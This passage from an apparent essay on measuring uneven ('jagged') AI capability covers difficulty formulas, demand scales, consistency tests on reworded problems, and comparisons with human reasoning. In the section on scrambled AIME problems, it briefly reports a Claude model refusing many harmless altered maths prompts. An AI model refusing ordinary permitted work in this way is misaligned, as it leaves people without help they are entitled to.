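A standard exercise in machine learning is to identify the species of 150 iris flowers from the length and width of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs on this exercise, using two formulas for the difficulty of each flower. One calculates what share of the ten flowers with the most similar measurements belong to another species. The other counts the questions needed to classify the flower with a decision tree, which is a series of questions about the measurements.

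| Difficulty formula | Most capable program | Most general program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of similar flowers from other species | A neural network | A decision tree with a statistical rule at its ends |
| Number of questions in a decision tree | A linear discriminant | A support vector machine |

Neither formula uses anyone's opinion of which flowers are hard, yet the four winners are all different. The top places aren't very informative, though, because the two winners under the second formula had nearly identical results, with capabilities of 4.80 and 4.65 and spreads of 0.379 and 0.368. Under both formulas, most programs were quite general, with averages of 0.75 and 0.84. Changing the formula affected which program came first much more than whether the programs as a group seemed jagged.

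The choice of measure can matter more for a single system, which can be even by one measure and uneven by another. The calculator with room for twelve digits, which looked jagged by human working time, has a spread of zero if difficulty is the number of digits in the answer. Its spread is greater than zero if difficulty is the number of small multiplications in the long method, because it fails some problems with 24 and solves some with 36. Both numbers are real properties of the problem that anyone can calculate, but the first measures the space the answer takes up and the second measures the work of finding it.

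A researcher free to choose any formula for difficulty could make any agent look perfectly general by rating everything it can do as easier than everything it can't. Even the calculator that multiplies only even numbers would have a spread of zero if odd numbers counted as harder. The researcher therefore has to choose the formula for some reason other than the agent's results.

No difficulty formula can make every agent look perfectly general, though. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that if two agents both have a spread of zero, the more capable one can do everything the other can. But a person and a language model can each do things the other can't, so at least one of them must be uneven under any difficulty formula that covers all those tasks. In the symmetry argument, the gap belonged to both minds equally. We can use a difficulty formula to tell which of them is uneven, or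 whether both are, but the answer may change with the formula.

Even researchers who agree on the order of difficulty may disagree about how wide each level is. Suppose there are four levels. One agent solves levels 1 and 3, and another solves levels 1, 2 and 4. If the levels are equally wide, both agents have a spread of 1.4. If level 2 is twice as wide as the others, the first agent's spread rises to 2 and it becomes more jagged than the second. If level 4 is twice as wide instead, the second agent becomes more jagged than the first.

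The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI research lacks scales with equal steps. Scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test suggests that someone is better at maths than a person who scores 4, but not that they are 50% better. Capability and spread have the same units as difficulty, so they share this problem whenever the difficulty levels are just "low", "medium" and "high". Kt is a better scale in this respect, because each step doubles the search.

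### Another formula for spread

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation should measure generality instead of intelligence. An average score isn't enough, they say, because two systems with the same average may be very different. One may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones. They propose using spread to tell such systems apart, and they credit the measure to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula is different:

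S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. This formula measures how far the successes are from h̄, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far the curve is from a perfect step. The results for the three agents with a capability of 5 are very different.

| Agent | Spread (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Spread (Dhar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves all of the easier half | 0 | 3.2 |
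| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Solves only the harder half | 7.1 | 3.2 |

The second formula gives the same spread to an agent that fails only on easy tasks and one that fails only on hard tasks, but Dhar and colleagues wanted to distinguish these two agents.

The second formula also makes agents look less general as they improve. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty Ψ has a squared spread of Ψ³/12. If Ψ rises from 5 to 10, the agent's spread rises from 3.2 to 9.1 and its generality falls from 0.31 to 0.11, even though it can still solve everything it could before. By this formula, an agent that solves only tasks with difficulties between 7 and 7.5 is about thirty times more general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 5.

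The argument that averages hide important differences is still sound, and the 2021 formula supports it. But the formula from Dhar and colleagues measures generality by how narrow a band of difficulty the successes occupy, which rewards a kind of specialisation.

### Demand scales for language models

Nobody has a practical way to calculate the shortest program behind a question about medical law. To test language models, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) instead used written descriptions of difficulty in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their collection of rated questions is called *ADeLe*, short for "annotated demand levels".

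Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of them, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five human raters.

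*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls these "absolute demand scales". They let researchers draw an agent characteristic curve for each kind of ability. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions whose levels on all other scales are the same or lower. The 18 abilities form the model's profile.

These abilities depend less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculated that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

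The ratings also helped predict which questions a model would get right. The researchers trained a predictor for each of 15 models, using the 18 levels and a rating of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score, weighted towards the better models, was 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for new tasks and about 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The levels therefore capture something that affects whether language models succeed. This doesn't show that level 4 in logic is as hard as level 4 in chemistry, because the predictor can learn a different relationship for each scale.

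The test's questions are no longer hard enough for newer models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of 21 models, found that at least one model had passed level 5 on every scale, although it had no data for Anthropic's Claude models. No question is rated above 5, so estimates of ability beyond that level are extrapolations.

According to the same analysis, the method can misplace a model's weaknesses. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science, and a question needs level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. The model will probably fail because of the natural science. But the method counts this as a failure in formal science, where the question's level is highest, and leaves it out of the natural science score. This makes the strong ability look weaker than it is and discards some evidence of the weak one, so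 a very jagged model may get too smooth a profile.

### Are the levels anchored to people?

Zhou and colleagues describe their measurements as "non-populational", and *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls the scales "population-independent". The population here is the set of AI systems being compared. On many other measures, adding new models to that set changes the scores of old ones. The study's conclusion, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, lists "overfitting to specific populations of benchmarks and AI systems" among the problems the method addresses.

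The levels do depend on people. For most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues looked at how many people reach each stage and noticed that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They extended this rule of thumb to all the scales so that a level would mean the same thing on each. The scale for the length of a question uses the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, much like METR's time horizons.

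By this rule, a model with an ability of 4 on every scale would have a flat profile because its abilities are equally rare among people. Jaggedness measured this way is still relative to humans, even though GPT-4o can rate a new question without any human results for it.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, used human results from school assessments and reasoning tests to check the rule that each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by 10. They estimated that the actual divisor was about 32 for the length of a question, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Moving up two levels would make success about a thousand times rarer for length and 26 times rarer for knowledge, but would hardly change it for comprehension. A profile that looks flat on the published scales would be very uneven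 if the levels matched shares of the population.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The tests hadn't sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how a random person alive today would do. They checked this method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international maths and science assessment, where the subgroups' own results were closer to the full sample's than the predictions were. On questions about understanding other minds, people seemed to do better at higher levels, probably because there were too few examples. Still, the estimates differ so much between scales that a single rule for all of them looks doubtful.

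Romero and colleagues keep the human anchor but want to correct it. They deny that this is circular, and compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then using it to measure both feet and other objects. The comparison works for length because a different foot would change every measurement by the same factor, so a table twice as long as it is wide would still have those proportions. But each of the 18 scales has its own link to human performance. If people became a hundred times less likely to solve any given logic problem and stayed the same at everything else, the original rule would move logic problems up two levels, and every model's ability in logic would move up with them. A model with a flat profile would then have a peak in logic, even though its answers had not changed.

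## Can unevenness be shown inside one system, with no outside comparison?

Some comparisons can show unevenness without a difficulty formula. Suppose a system can sort fifty numbers from smallest to largest but gives the wrong answer when asked which is smallest. The right answer is the first item in its own sorted list, so its performance is uneven regardless of what people or other machines find hard.

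This argument relies on *containment*. One task contains another when solving the first requires, or logically includes, solving the second, so a system that succeeds at the whole should also succeed at the part. Two prompts that state the same problem contain each other, so a system should do equally well on both, as with the multiplication problems printed in black and in blue. If it does worse on one, any difficulty formula that rates a part no harder than the whole will give the system a spread above zero.

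A single pair of answers proves little, because a system may make random errors. Suppose each problem has seven versions and a system gets each version right 95% of the time. It will get all seven right for only about 70% of the problems, but it is unreliable rather than uneven, because it does equally well on every version. A good test therefore repeats each question several times and compares success rates.

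The two versions must also be closely related. Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 both follow from the usual axioms of mathematics, so formally each implies the other, but nobody would call a person uneven for being able to prove only the second. The argument works when a trivial step leads from one version to the other, such as swapping the two sides of an equation. Calling a step trivial is a judgement about difficulty, but swapping two sides takes very few operations on any ordinary computer, so the judgement depends little on who makes it.

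### The same problem in other words

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on 103 theorems whose statements a computer had checked in the proof language Lean. Each theorem was reworded in up to eight ways, and the models were asked whether each version was true or false. One kind of rewording swapped the sides of a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" became "0 ≤ √x". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of these wrong and GPT-4o got none wrong, but GPT-4o did worse than Claude when a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". A model that accepts one version of a theorem and rejects another must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows whether the theorem is true.

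In a smaller set of 50 theorems, all nine models judged 43 correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 2 of the 43, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18. These errors were mostly repeatable. When Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times, Haiku consistently failed some rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it judged correctly in the original wording. Including occasional failures raised the figure only to 37.5%.

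Some of the rewordings were not equivalent to the originals. Of 15 that changed a connecting phrase, seven turned a one-way theorem into an "if and only if" statement. For example, if a number divides both *a* and *b*, it also divides their sum, but the reverse is false, since 2 divides 3 + 5 but neither 3 nor 5. Models were right to reject these rewordings. Thomas and Thomas found such errors by looking for rewordings that at least six of the nine models failed after passing the original. This is an easy way to catch bad questions, but it would also remove questions that exposed a real weakness most models shared, so the remaining results may make the models look more consistent than they are.

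No model did best on all eight kinds of rewording, so which model looks most consistent depends partly on the mix of rewordings. Containment can show that a model is uneven without weighting the tasks, but measuring how uneven it is requires weighting them.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested an even simpler equivalence: if A happened before B, then B happened after A. Models sometimes gave incompatible answers when the question swapped A and B. Some answered "before" more often than "after". Others analysed the pair in the opposite order from the question and did not reverse the result.

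Results from the summer and autumn of 2026 show smaller effects in advanced mathematics. *Magenta* (2026) reworded every problem in that year's AIME contest while keeping the numbers and answers the same. The larger of two K2-Horizon models fell from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and the smaller fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of three. Both models scored 100% on both versions when they worked with a system that checked their reasoning in Lean. In *MathAdv* (2026), most models more often proved only the original theorem than only an equivalent version. The numbers were small, but random errors would be equally common on both versions, so the imbalance suggests that the models had learned something about the original wording.

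Changing the numbers in a problem is a weaker test than changing the words, because 3,417 × 5,829 is harder than 3 × 5 for anyone who works digit by digit. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, changes both names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined several older models that do worse on the changed problems and found different causes. One struggled with arithmetic on larger numbers, though its reasoning seemed mostly intact, and another recovered when the prompt was more clearly structured. For two models, the only remaining explanation was that they were repeating patterns from their training data.

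The drop can be very small in a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in original and changed forms. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and only 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. The same model failed rewordings of 18 out of 43 theorems, partly because each theorem had several rewordings and one failure was enough to count. Thomas and Thomas also made Haiku answer only "true" or "false", without working anything out first. But reasoning doesn't eliminate these failures. DeepSeek R1 reasoned before answering and still failed a rewording of 18.4% of the theorems it knew.

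Adding a sentence to a problem can also leave its answer unchanged. The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence describes a question in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190 with or without the remark. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. This is close to a strict test, although a reader might reasonably suspect that the five small kiwis are meant to be left out.

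Some tests alter the text so much that the model has to decode it as well as solve the problem. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the letters of each word or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. Twelve of the rewrites needed decoding, and the prompt explained how to do it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Nemotron-7B, a small open model, lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts.

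Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper. A scrambled problem requires both decoding the text and solving the plain problem, so a model that can solve the plain version may still fail the scrambled one. Calling that result uneven depends on decoding being easy, and the evidence that it is easy comes from humans. One of the 13 changes, which inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, comes much closer to leaving the problem strictly equivalent to the original, and all the models handled changes of that general kind fairly well.

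### Reaching the whole without the part

A cricketer can catch a ball without being able to calculate its path, because calculating is only one way to plan a catch. Someone who wrongly assumed that catching requires the calculation would think the cricketer had succeeded at the whole task but failed at part of it. Many tests of AI could rest on a similar mistaken assumption, that the steps people take are the steps a task requires.

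The mistake can't happen with the sorted list because its first item is the answer to the smaller question, so any method that produces the list also produces that answer. This is strict inclusion, whereas an *assumed prerequisite* is a step that people usually need to reach the answer but a system may not.

To say where the director of a certain film was born, a person would normally identify the director and then recall the birthplace. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models sometimes answer such two-step questions correctly without answering the sub-questions correctly. This isn't necessarily a failure of containment, because a model may have learned a direct link between the film and the town. The study also found that models sometimes answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong, at rates of up to 18%. That doesn't violate containment,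 because the full question also requires combining the two answers.

The sub-question may not be part of the original question. In an example from *Operadic consistency* (2026), a model correctly answered "Greek mythology" to a question about the birthplace of the ancient sculptor Eutychides. When the question came in two steps, the model correctly named the birthplace as Sicyon but then answered "Corinthia", the region where Sicyon lies. The second step was open-ended enough to allow a geographical answer, so the model had answered a different question.

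Even contradictions that seem purely logical can depend on knowledge about the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a model might accept "a person breathing" as plausible but reject "a dentist breathing". Every dentist is a person, but what is plausible for a person needn't be plausible for every kind of person. For example, "a person giving birth" is plausible but "a newborn giving birth" isn't. The model's answers about breathing conflict only if we add that all living people breathe. The model almost certainly has this basic knowledge, so the example is still good evidence of unevenness.

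Scores can mislead in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) proposed a *consistency score*, the probability that a model solves an easy problem given that it has solved a harder one. The score is the sum, over all pairs, of the model's success rate on the easy problem times its success rate on the hard one, divided by the sum of its success rates on the hard problems. If a model solves the easy problem 100% of the time and the hard one 80% of the time in one pair, and 50% and 40% in another, its score is (0.8 + 0.2) / 1.2, or about 0.83. Although the score is below 1, the model does better on the easy problem in both pairs, so neither pair violates containment.

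### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the model still failed 40% of the time at each of two tasks: producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example. When telling examples from non-examples, the models gave wrong answers about 27% of the time (the published failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme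 has alternating rhymes, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

However, knowing a concept's definition doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Finding a rhyme that fits a poem takes a suitable vocabulary as well as knowledge of what a rhyme scheme is. Mancoridis and colleagues use human understanding to connect definition and use. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if any human who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. This works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone and still gets the concept wrong. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the related point that good explanations are hard to give without understanding, "at least for human agents".

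The potemkin rate therefore measures human-relative jaggedness. Someone who took machines as the baseline could devise the opposite test, which would check whether people who can use a concept can also define it. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Their ability might seem very odd compared with that of a model that had learned to use and state the rule together.

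A second test from the same study comes closer to needing no outside comparison. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its own text was an example. On the scale where 1 means guessing, scores ran from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about a third of cases. Some of these disagreements aren't signs of incoherence, since a person who draws a horse badly can still see that it doesn't look like a horse. In a third test, models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the least coherent models in the second test, were among the three best in this one, so the two tests can't both be measuring a single trait called coherence.

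Companies have since replaced all of these models, but a similar gap appeared in some tests from October 2026. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character knows or believes with how well they apply it, for example to predict what the character will do. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but applied them correctly 27.5% of the time. On a second set, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at the applied questions. Prompts and other interventions closed part of the gap. Its size and even its direction depend on the model and the questions.

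### The 15 puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to it. Each solution listed a random starting board, then the tile to move at each step, then a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved. A "teacher" program supplied the moves, and the model learned to predict the next symbol.

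The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards. It played exactly the moves the teacher would have played on 2,996, found a different solution on two, and failed the other two. It hadn't seen any of these boards in training, and the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

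The solved board is an unusually clean test of containment. Every successful solution ended with the tiles in order and the model correctly producing a full stop, so it had handled that exact position thousands of times. A player who looks at the board can't get the position right at the end of a game and wrong at the start. But the model is given only the starting board and the moves so far, not the current board, and those symbols are very different in the two cases. It may have learned to stop when the teacher's routine ends, without checking whether the tiles are in order.

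The model's performance is uneven even if checking the tiles is only the human way of knowing when to stop. That would explain how the model can succeed at the whole task and fail at one part of it, but the rules of the puzzle still make the two positions identical, and those rules don't depend on human players.

The model's failures partly track how rare similar boards are in training, which can be counted. Rarity is a common source of difficulty for machines. It fits the failures better than the smallest number of moves that solves a board, because the model is nearly perfect on typical boards and much worse on boards that need fewer moves. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would most likely include none.

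But boards at the other extreme are rare too. The hardest need 80 moves, and Bhatia writes that the model can solve the hardest puzzles. If that includes boards near the limit, then how often the model saw boards at each distance from the solution isn't enough to explain which boards it can solve. The number of tiles already in place may be a better guide. On average, a random board has only one of its 16 squares correct, counting the gap, and a very hard board usually looks just as scrambled, so it resembles the boards the model started from in training. A board one move from the solution has 14 squares correct, which makes it unlike any of them.

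### The same test on people

People also solve a problem in one form and fail it in another. The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4.

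In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the Wason selection task about drinking. The four cards stood for people and showed "drinking beer", "drinking Coke", "16" and "22", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About 73% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved an abstract version. By these figures, nearly three-quarters of students like these can solve the drinking version but fail the abstract one.

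Leda Cosmides, an evolutionary psychologist, invented unfamiliar rules about who had earned the right to a benefit. About three-quarters of her students also solved puzzles based on these rules, so familiarity with drinking laws isn't the whole explanation. She concluded that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that the two versions are different tasks. In the card version, the player has to find out whether the rule is false, while in the bar the rule is given and the player has to find out who is breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking law but doesn't make it false. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, who study logic and reasoning, made a similar distinction. They added that a single bad card shows the card rule is false, so a player might reasonably wait to see one card before choosing the next, whereas each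 drinker is a separate case.

This objection is strong against the classic pair, but it doesn't explain every result. Cosmides also used a dull office version in which students looked for documents that broke a filing rule. The task was to find violations, as in the bar version, but only about a quarter of students chose the right cards. Some of the gap therefore seems to remain when the two tasks are more alike, and to that extent people are uneven by the same standard as the models.

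Language models show a similar sensitivity to content. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked models about sentences with identical grammar that described either plausible or absurd events. A model could say what a hawk did to a snake, but when the sentence had a bicycle orbiting an ambulance, it answered that the bicycle "cycled around". Without extended reasoning, the median gap between plausible and absurd sentences was 26.8 percentage points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek.

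These numbers don't establish that people, with a gap of 73 points, are more uneven than Claude. As with the ARC games, the choice of test affects who looks worse. The selection task became famous because people often get it wrong, and Bhatia's solved board is worth writing about because his model gets it wrong. A fair comparison would have to give people and AI models the same pairs of equivalent problems.

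## Do AI systems have an order of difficulty of their own?

Bhatia's model failed on puzzle boards that people find trivial but that were unlike almost anything in its training data. Failures that look random to a person may follow a regular order based on what a model has learned. If so, some of what people call jaggedness comes from ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans rather than for the model.

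### Likely and unlikely text

The best-known evidence for such an order comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Language models first learn by predicting the next word in internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better when a task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if neither should matter. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

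One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the" becomes "gur". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same number of places, regardless of the message's content. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the sentences when the answer was likely text, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Its mistakes also tended towards likely text. For example, it wrote "others" instead of "otters" in a sentence about collaborating with otters.

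GPT-4 also did much better on common versions of a task than on rare ones:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Frequency in internet text explains GPT-4's lower accuracy at sorting in reverse alphabetical order better than direction does. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). McCoy and colleagues found that internet text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while the two orders for numbers are about equally common.

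Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places takes as many steps as decoding one that shifts each letter by 13, but the 12-place shift is more than a hundred times rarer online, and GPT-4 did worse on it. GPT-4's performance therefore looks uneven if we measure difficulty by the number of steps, and more orderly if we measure it by rarity. Neither measure depends on what people find hard, although rarity does depend on what people write.

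### What changed with reasoning models

These scores are out of date. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The model scored 100% on the common task of joining first letters and 99.9% on the rarer task of joining second letters.

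Although o1 was equally accurate on both versions, it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter one. A measure that divides success by computing resources, as Goertzel's does, would still show a gap. However, three of the five pairs of tasks needed almost the same amount of reasoning in both versions.

The gap in accuracy also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was more accurate at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. One task can therefore be harder for a model than another even if an easy test shows no difference in accuracy between them.

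*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found more signs of the same order of difficulty. Its method, which has a model work out a general strategy for a task, helped most with the less common shifts. It also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. But rarity didn't explain all the results, since with a shift of 10 the method improved the results of Llama 3.1 405B and worsened those of GPT-4o, which often mixed up the positions of *s* and *t* in the alphabet.

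Common and rare tasks may differ in more than frequency, so the strongest evidence that frequency matters comes from controlled training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed artificial tasks into ordinary training text at chosen rates. One task was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The models ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Only the larger models learned tasks that appeared rarely.

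This suggests how models trained on similar data could share an order of difficulty. A small model learns the common tasks, and a larger one learns those and some rarer ones. But how often a task appears on the internet is probably a poorer guide to what is difficult for today's leading models, because companies also train them heavily on subjects where answers can be checked, such as maths and code.

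### Estimating difficulty from the models' results

Outsiders usually can't count how often a task appears in a leading model's training data, because companies keep the data private. They can still estimate difficulty from the models' answers. The results below are invented.

| Question | Adults who succeed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Mongolia | 40% | right | right | right |
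| Translate a legal sentence into Latin | 1% | wrong | right | right |
| Sort 13 words alphabetically | 95% | wrong | wrong | right |
| Sort 13 words in reverse | 90% | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Model B looks very jagged by human standards because it fails the two questions that nearly every adult can answer and passes the one that almost no adult can. But the table orders the questions by how many models answered them correctly, and in that order none of the three models is jagged, because each succeeds up to some point and fails everything after it.

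*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, extends this idea to results that aren't so tidy. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if their ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. A computer program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers.

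The Rasch model assumes that a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. All the questions then rank the test-takers in the same order, which is the condition for one rescaling of difficulty to remove the jaggedness of a whole group. Fitting the model produces a list of difficulties even if the AI systems have completely different strengths, so the list is evidence that they share an order only if it also predicts results that weren't used in the fit.

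Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how difficult the questions in six sets were for language models, using public results from more than 4,000 models for each set. They sorted each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, then tested Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the estimates. The Qwen3 models' accuracy consistently fell from the easier groups to the harder ones.

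The order also helped predict the effects of training. When the researchers trained a model on one group of questions, it improved most on groups of similar difficulty, and the gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On groups of very different difficulty, the model sometimes did worse than before training. This suggests that the order is more than a summary of old test results.

These findings concern averages over groups of about 75 to 1,200 questions. Average accuracy can fall smoothly even if a model fails some individual questions that most other models answer correctly. Kordi and colleagues also estimated difficulty separately for each set, so we can't use their scale to judge whether a model is uneven between, say, maths and reading.

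### How much does one factor explain?

Researchers can compare subjects by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

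*Principal component analysis* summarises many such relationships at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture what remains. With two benchmarks, the first sum captures all the variation if the scores are perfectly correlated and half if they are uncorrelated.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. All its listed weights were positive, so a model that scored highly on it tended to do well on everything. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and some advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

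Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much stronger general factor. One component explained 90% of the variation between 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. The usual figure for people taking a range of mental tests is 40–60%. This seems to contradict the idea that abilities are more strongly correlated in humans than in AI.

But the two percentages aren't comparable. Krakauer's models came out over more than two years, during which AI improved at almost everything. If researchers gave reading, maths and running tests to children aged 5 to 15, the results would also be highly correlated, because older children are better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among children of the same age. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks that cover models from many different years.

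Krakauer also divided the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later period included only four models, and with so few, four unrelated benchmarks would give about 60% on average. The 64% is therefore weak evidence either that a general factor remained or that it declined as models became more specialised. Krakauer also warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

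Larger samples haven't settled how many factors there are. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac, who found that one general factor explained about 66% of the variation across 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with an earlier analysis that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that researchers spent decades choosing a suitable range of tests for people, and that AI systems may need a different one.

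A strong general factor also has more than one possible cause. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, from a "contingent" one, in which companies work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Either could produce the same benchmark scores. But if the contingent explanation is right, a model could be far behind on any skill that companies haven't tried to improve, and today's benchmarks might not reveal it.

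### Similar shapes at different levels

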